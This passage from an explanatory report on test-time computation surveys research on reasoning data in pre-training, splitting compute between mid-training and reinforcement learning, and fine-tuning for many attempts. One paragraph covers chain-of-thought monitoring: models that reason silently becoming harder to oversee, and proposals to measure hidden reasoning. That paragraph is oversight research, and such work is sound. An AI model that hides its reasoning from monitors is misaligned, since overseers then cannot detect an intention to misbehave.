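Data on token use suggest that better models use the tokens they save to work on harder problems. Raschka found that Astra needed fewer tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reach the same accuracy, but didn't consistently use fewer tokens across all effort settings. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model of the same generation as Sol, used about 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar results. Raschka compares this to a mathematics exam, in which a well-prepared student needs less scrap paper. A shorter chain of thought may therefore mean that the model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it is only weak evidence that the model does the same reasoning without writing it out.

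This makes it harder to draw a fixed line between what a model can do by itself and what test-time computation adds. The sentence that Kojima and colleagues added to the prompt raised text-davinci-002's score on simple arithmetic problems, and the gain reflected how much that model needed to write out. A better-trained model could solve many of the same problems directly, so written steps would help it less. The benefit would reappear on longer problems, where the better model also needs to write out its steps.

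People who regard test-time computation as a source of ability can easily accept this, since looping adds sequential operations just as writing does. But the evidence on perplexity shows that training determines how much a model gets done in each run, so the number of written steps a problem requires depends on the model's training as well as on the problem.

The same evidence supports the view that reasoning ability comes from pre-training more directly than most experiments with prompts or decoding do, because an ability that appears in an immediate answer needs no chain of thought to bring it out. The evidence is less clear on the view that the ability comes from training on worked reasoning. OpenAI's study links no-CoT capability to the base model, before any reinforcement learning, which seems to count against that view. However, perplexity alone isn't enough to tell how much of the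 improvement came from worked reasoning in the base models' training data. Reinforcement learning also remains the best-documented way to make a model use a very long chain of thought well, and silent reasoning has so far not replaced such chains.

The main consequence for oversight is that people may lose a useful source of information about what a model is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), by about 40 researchers from leading developers and other organisations, argued that reading a model's reasoning is an imperfect but promising way to detect an intention to misbehave, and that it might not last. OpenAI's 2025 study found that longer chains are generally easier to monitor, meaning that they help an observer better predict the model's behaviour. The researchers trained a series of models with pre-training budgets that differed by a factor of up to about 100, gave them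 all reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and compared them at equal levels of ability. In general, a smaller model that reasoned at length could roughly match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. However, it used more computation per answer and could be slightly less capable, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The researchers trained each model only once and measured ability only in mathematics, science and programming, so the tax may differ elsewhere. OpenAI has since reported that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in its 2026 study it expects the trend to continue as models improve. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Redwood Research recommends that developers track no-CoT time horizons as a lower bound on how much reasoning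 a model could do unseen. Its *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* also proposes a measure of hidden sequential computation that developers can calculate from a model's architecture and planned use before training it.

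## How training can prepare a model to use test-time computation

If developers know that a model will be used to reason at length, revise its answers or make many attempts, they can train it for that use. SCoRe rewards a model's second answer, and Roberts and colleagues' scaling law accounts for the number of attempts when setting a model's size. Researchers have tried similar ideas at every other stage of training. In several of their experiments, the option that scored best right after one stage was no longer best after later stages, or once the model could make many attempts.

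### Reasoning data in pre-training

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, tested whether it matters how early a model is trained on worked reasoning. They trained four models with 8 billion parameters from scratch, each on a trillion tokens. The first was trained only on general text, mathematics and code. For the other three, a fifth of the tokens came from questions with worked answers. The second model used a large and varied set with short answers, averaging about 550 tokens. The third used a small set of 1.2 million examples, with answers that strong models had written and that averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The fourth used both sets. Akter and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models on the small set. The tests after fine-tuning were harder, so the two columns of average scores are not comparable.

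| Reasoning data in pre-training | After pre-training | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, with twice the fine-tuning data | 52.7 | 34.0 |
| Small set | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied set | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both sets | 64.1 | 51.0 |

Even with twice the fine-tuning data, the first model did not catch up with the weakest of the others. But it came within 3 points of that model in mathematics and slightly passed it in science, so most of the remaining difference was in programming. The other models had already trained on about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data, so the test was uneven and does not show that later training can never make up the difference.

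Akter and colleagues then applied a fairly short run of reinforcement learning to the first and last models. The model with early reasoning data averaged 56.7% on eight tests, against 37.9% for the other, and scored 45.2% against 12.3% on AIME 2024. They conclude that the advantage grows with each stage of training. However, their scores for the same eight tests before reinforcement learning average 56.9% and 36.1%, so the early advantage lasted through this stage but narrowed from about 21 points to 19.

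The large, varied set helped much more in pre-training, but the small set was much better for fine-tuning. Repetition may explain part of the pre-training difference, since filling 200 billion tokens from the small set means going through it roughly 16 times. The three models with early reasoning data averaged 45.0 after fine-tuning on the small set and 31.5 after fine-tuning on the large one. Answer length seems to explain much of this gap. When Akter and colleagues fine-tuned one model on only the answers in the large set that were longer than 4,096 tokens, about 2% of the total, it scored 42.7 instead of 32.8.

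Adding the small set to the large one in pre-training made no difference before fine-tuning, but improved performance by 4 points after it. A developer who compared only the pre-trained models would have seen no benefit and left the small set out. However, fine-tuning used the same small set, so the benefit may depend on training on the same examples twice.

### Dividing computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning

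Training a model from scratch for every experiment is expensive, so most researchers work with mid-training instead. Zhang, Neubig and Yue asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning. They started with a base model trained on their artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. In both stages, most of the new problems had 11 to 14 operations.

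To compare the two stages, they converted reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens. For a model with P parameters, mid-training takes about 6P operations per token. Reinforcement learning takes about 2P to generate a token, 2P to run a reference copy of the model on it and 6P to learn from it. That makes 10P, or 5/3 as much:

equivalent tokens = (5/3) · N · r · L

where N is the number of problems used, r the number of attempts at each and L the length of an attempt. They used six attempts and a length of 2,048 tokens, so 100 training steps with 1,024 problems each count as about 2.1 billion tokens. Since 2,048 was the maximum length for a problem and its answer together, the formula probably overstates what reinforcement learning took, which favours mid-training in the comparison.

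Zhang, Neubig and Yue tried five ways of splitting computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning, from mid-training alone to reinforcement learning alone. Pass@1 was highest with 20% of the computation spent on reinforcement learning for new problems with 11 to 14 operations, and with 80% for problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any in training. On the longest problems, combining mid-training with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. They explain that mid-training supplies the basic patterns, which reinforcement learning then extends through trial and error.

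The advantage of combining the stages also depended on the budget. With the equivalent of 8.4 billion tokens or more, reinforcement learning alone gave the best pass@128 on the longest problems. With enough attempts during training, the model may learn on its own what mid-training would have taught it. The experiments used small models (100 million parameters) and a single kind of problem, so the best percentages are unlikely to carry over to other models.

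Ordinary base models seem to need this preparation more. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) studied seven open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. Applying reinforcement learning directly to most of them left their AIME scores near zero. Mid-training on about 27 billion tokens, followed by reinforcement learning, raised the average score across six reasoning tests from under 12 to between 29 and 42. The mid-trained models also received much more training, so this comparison doesn't show how best to divide a fixed training budget.

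Runwal and colleagues found that the choice of data mattered more in mid-training than in reinforcement learning. When they included science in the mid-training data, later reinforcement learning raised scores on the hardest part of GPQA by 17 to 28 points. Varying the mix of subjects in reinforcement learning moved the overall average by less than 2 points. Mid-training changed more than 90% of the weights and reinforcement learning about 5%. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning refines what the model learned in mid-training, although the number of weights that change is only a rough guide to how much a model has learned.

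### Making Llama respond to reward

Gandhi and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B gained much less than Qwen-2.5-3B from the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OctoThinker*, saw a similar difference in mathematics. As training went on, Llama typically began its responses with an empty answer box, then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. The researchers tried to fix this by mid-training Llama on different mixtures of data and then running the same kind of reinforcement learning on each version.

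The quality of the mathematical web pages affected scores mainly after reinforcement learning. After 20 billion tokens of mid-training, a carefully filtered collection gave only slightly better scores than an older one. After reinforcement learning, the version trained on the filtered pages improved greatly, while the other improved little and still repeated itself. The amount of data had a similar delayed effect. Versions with 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of mid-training scored about the same at first, but the 100-billion-token version did better after reinforcement learning.

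Long worked solutions also helped, but they made reinforcement learning unstable. Answers suddenly grew much longer and accuracy collapsed. Wang and colleagues stabilized it with a more detailed prompt and a limit on answer length that rose in stages from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens.

In their final recipe, they trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages, then made three copies and trained one on long solutions, one on short solutions and one on a mixture, using 20 billion more tokens for each. Before reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter copy trained on long solutions had the lowest average on four mathematics tests, 23.5%, compared with 25.5% for short solutions and 27.3% for the mixture. After reinforcement learning, it was the best of the three and about equal to Qwen2.5-3B. Among the 1-billion-parameter models, however, the copy trained on long solutions did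 slightly worse than the others. Smaller models may be less able to use long reasoning.

Stronger reasoning models wrote the long solutions, so some of Llama's improvement may be ordinary distillation. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) used data the model had generated itself, with several approaches to each problem. After reinforcement learning, average pass@64 was 48.1%, compared with 44.2% without this mid-training and 45.7% with STaR instead. The advantage grew with the number of attempts. Training on 16 approaches sometimes worked better than training on 64. The paper suggests a reason: reinforcement learning compared 16 attempts at a time, so one group could include most of the approaches the model had learned.

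### Written thoughts in ordinary text

Web pages usually leave out much of the reasoning behind what they state. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) tried to add it with a method they call thinking mid-training. They had a large open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, insert short "thoughts" into ordinary text wherever a reader might need an intermediate step. A smaller model first learned to predict this expanded text, including the thoughts. In a second stage, it received the beginning of a passage, wrote its own thoughts and then continued the passage. The large model compared the continuation with the original text and gave a reward if they matched well enough. This reward allows reinforcement learning on text that has no question or checkable answer.

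The last step was ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The table shows Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on four mathematics tests and the hardest part of GPQA.

| Mid-training | Before the last step (%) | After the last step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 12.0 |
| Ordinary text | 10.0 | 16.5 |
| Text with thoughts | 22.2 | 34.8 |
| Text with thoughts, then reward for useful thoughts | 33.9 | 38.4 |

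Tan and colleagues conclude that thinking mid-training helps a model benefit from later training. Learning from text with thoughts increased the gain from the last training step from about 7 points to nearly 13. But the model that had also learned from reward gained only 4.5 points in that step. Its final score was the highest mainly because it was already good at reasoning. The inserted thoughts also came from a much stronger model, so the comparison with ordinary text doesn't show how much of the benefit came from learning to reason early and how much from the stronger model's help.

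The recipe did little for Qwen3-8B, a stronger base model. Without this mid-training, it averaged 59.0% on the same five tests. Training on text with thoughts lowered its average to 42.9%, and the reward stage then raised it to 59.5%. Tan and colleagues had chosen Llama because its developers had not mid-trained it. Imitating another model's thoughts may hurt a model that already reasons well more than it helps.

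### Fine-tuning for many attempts

Supervised fine-tuning is usually done the same way whether the model will get one attempt at a problem or thousands. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* that this can lose much of the benefit of repeated sampling. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to answer problems from MATH without any working.

| Epochs | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) | pass@256 (%) | pass@4k (%) |
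|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 65.2 | 82.5 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 31.4 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 28.7 | 54.5 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 22.9 | 44.5 | 63.0 |

Each epoch raised pass@1 but lowered the scores for the largest numbers of attempts, because the model became too confident in its most likely answers, many of which were wrong.

For example, suppose two models answer the same two problems, each with three plausible answers, and the models share the same top answer on each problem. The top answer is right on the first problem, but on the second, one of the other two is right. On each problem, the cautious model gives the top answer a probability of 60% and the others 20% each, while the confident model gives it 98% and the others 1% each.

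| | Cautious model | Confident model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the right answer, first problem | 60% | 98% |
| Chance of the right answer, second problem | 20% | 1% |
| Average pass@1 | 40% | 49.5% |
| Average pass@10 | 95% | 55% |

With one attempt, confidence helps because it makes the model more reliable on the first problem. With ten attempts, both models almost certainly solve the first problem, so the difference in their scores comes mainly from the second. The cautious model has an 89% chance of solving it, and the confident one less than 10%. The ranking can't reverse like this on a single problem, where a higher pass@1 always means a higher pass@10.

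Ordinary fine-tuning reduces −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. It keeps pushing p up even when the model would already find the answer within a few attempts. Chen, Raventós and colleagues replaced this with the quantity that matters for N attempts:

loss = −log( 1 − (1 − p)^N )

The expression in the outer brackets is pass@N for that problem. The change to the weights is then the ordinary one multiplied by

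F = N · p · (1 − p)^(N−1) / ( 1 − (1 − p)^N )

With N = 16, F is 0.93 when p is 1%, 0.40 when p is 10% and about 0.0002 when p is 50%. Training therefore gives the most weight to problems the model would probably miss in all 16 attempts, and very little to problems it often solves in one. With N = 1, F is always 1, so the method is ordinary fine-tuning.

Training worked best when N was close to the number of attempts allowed in the test, and no single N was best for every number of attempts. The effect was smaller when the model was trained to write out its reasoning. After five epochs, ordinary fine-tuning scored 9.9% at pass@1 and 60.9% at pass@64, while an approximate version of the new method scored 7.8% and 64.3%.

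The steep decline in the first table may partly reflect lucky guesses, which are more likely when answers are more varied. Proof checkers rule these out. On the theorem-proving test MiniF2F, a model with ordinary fine-tuning solved 37.4% of the problems with about 4,000 attempts each, and one trained with a version of the remedy adapted to single proof steps solved 39.5% at its best setting. Five models trained with different limits on their confidence together solved 43.6%, compared with 39.5% for the ordinary model given the same total number of attempts. The remedy therefore still helps when lucky guesses are ruled out, but the gains are modest.

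### Choosing problems that respond to longer thinking

Developers can change the training problems rather than the loss. In *Beyond Correctness*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) proposed choosing "compute-responsive" problems, which a model fails at first but solves with additional reasoning. This resembles Zhang, Neubig and Yue's advice to train at the edge of a model's competence.

The researchers had Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode turned off, answer problems within 2,048 tokens. They kept only failures in which the model had finished its answer, because a longer limit might help with an unfinished answer only by letting the model complete it. The model then had up to four more attempts at each problem, two from scratch and two that checked and revised an earlier answer. A problem counted as compute-responsive if any of these attempts succeeded. Between 4% and 9% of problems were compute-responsive,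 depending on their source.

He, Li and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the model on 616 successful solutions to such problems. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies on 616 randomly chosen correct solutions, or on 616 solutions to problems the model had already solved. They tested each copy under different length limits on 106 new compute-responsive problems. The table shows the percentage solved.

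| Training solutions | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.4 | 24.5 | 34.9 | 37.7 |
| Already solved | 8.5 | 22.6 | 30.2 | 33.0 |
| Compute-responsive | 17.0 | 28.3 | 47.2 | 48.1 |

By definition, the original model solves none of these problems, so only the comparison among the fine-tuned models is informative. Compute-responsive training was best at every length. It was also best in a smaller comparison that used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and problems that were compute-responsive for that model. The same was true when Qwen3-8B learned from a larger model's feedback on Qwen3-8B's own attempts.

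He, Li and colleagues take this as evidence that training can teach a model to use test-time computation better, but the table only partly supports that claim. Raising the limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens added 31 points after compute-responsive training and 28 after training on random solutions. The method mostly made the model better at this kind of problem at every token limit. The samples were also small. On another 106 problems, training on already solved problems beat random selection by almost 10 points, the reverse of the order in the table.

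On a broader set of 735 problems, accuracy rose only from 50.6% to 51.8%, or about nine problems. The fine-tuned model also failed 14% of the problems that the original model had solved. Some of these failures were inevitable because He, Li and colleagues had chosen those problems because the original model solved them, but a developer would still want to include familiar problems in the training data.

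### A shared principle and conflicting recipes

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests choosing mid-training data by how well it prepares a model for later reinforcement learning, rather than by the model's scores beforehand. The same principle applies to test-time computation. If people will use a model with 256 attempts and a reliable checker, the developer should compare training recipes under those conditions. Chen, Raventós and colleagues' first model has its best pass@1 score after four epochs of training, but with 256 attempts, the one-epoch version scores more than 20 points higher than the four-epoch version.

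Following the principle takes a lot of compute, because comparing two ways to pre-train a model would mean running all the later stages on both. The best training also depends on how the model will be used. A model that will give a single answer should put most of its probability on its best guess, while a model that will make many attempts with a checker should spread it more widely. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually concentrates probability on fewer answers, so Chen, Zheng and colleagues also had to change the training to preserve rare solutions.

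Researchers also disagree about when to introduce reasoning data. Akter and colleagues recommend starting in pre-training. Runwal and colleagues, working with a 3-billion-parameter model, found that mid-training on reasoning worked best late, after the model had learned to handle long texts. The model then scored 23.6% on AIME 2024, compared with about 10% when they did the same mid-training earlier. They caution that the model may already have been stronger by the later starting point. Both findings can be right if a model benefits from varied reasoning data throughout pre-training and a higher concentration of it near the end, but neither experiment tested that combination.

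Researchers also disagree about how much to train on easy problems. Chen, Raventós and colleagues calculated that, late in the first epoch, further training on the easiest MATH problems lowered pass@256, so their method gives such problems very little weight. Zhang, Neubig and Yue set aside 20% of their mid-training for problems the model could already solve, to keep it from forgetting how. Each choice suits its purpose, because a lower success rate on easy problems hardly changes the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, but it does matter to someone who asks only once.
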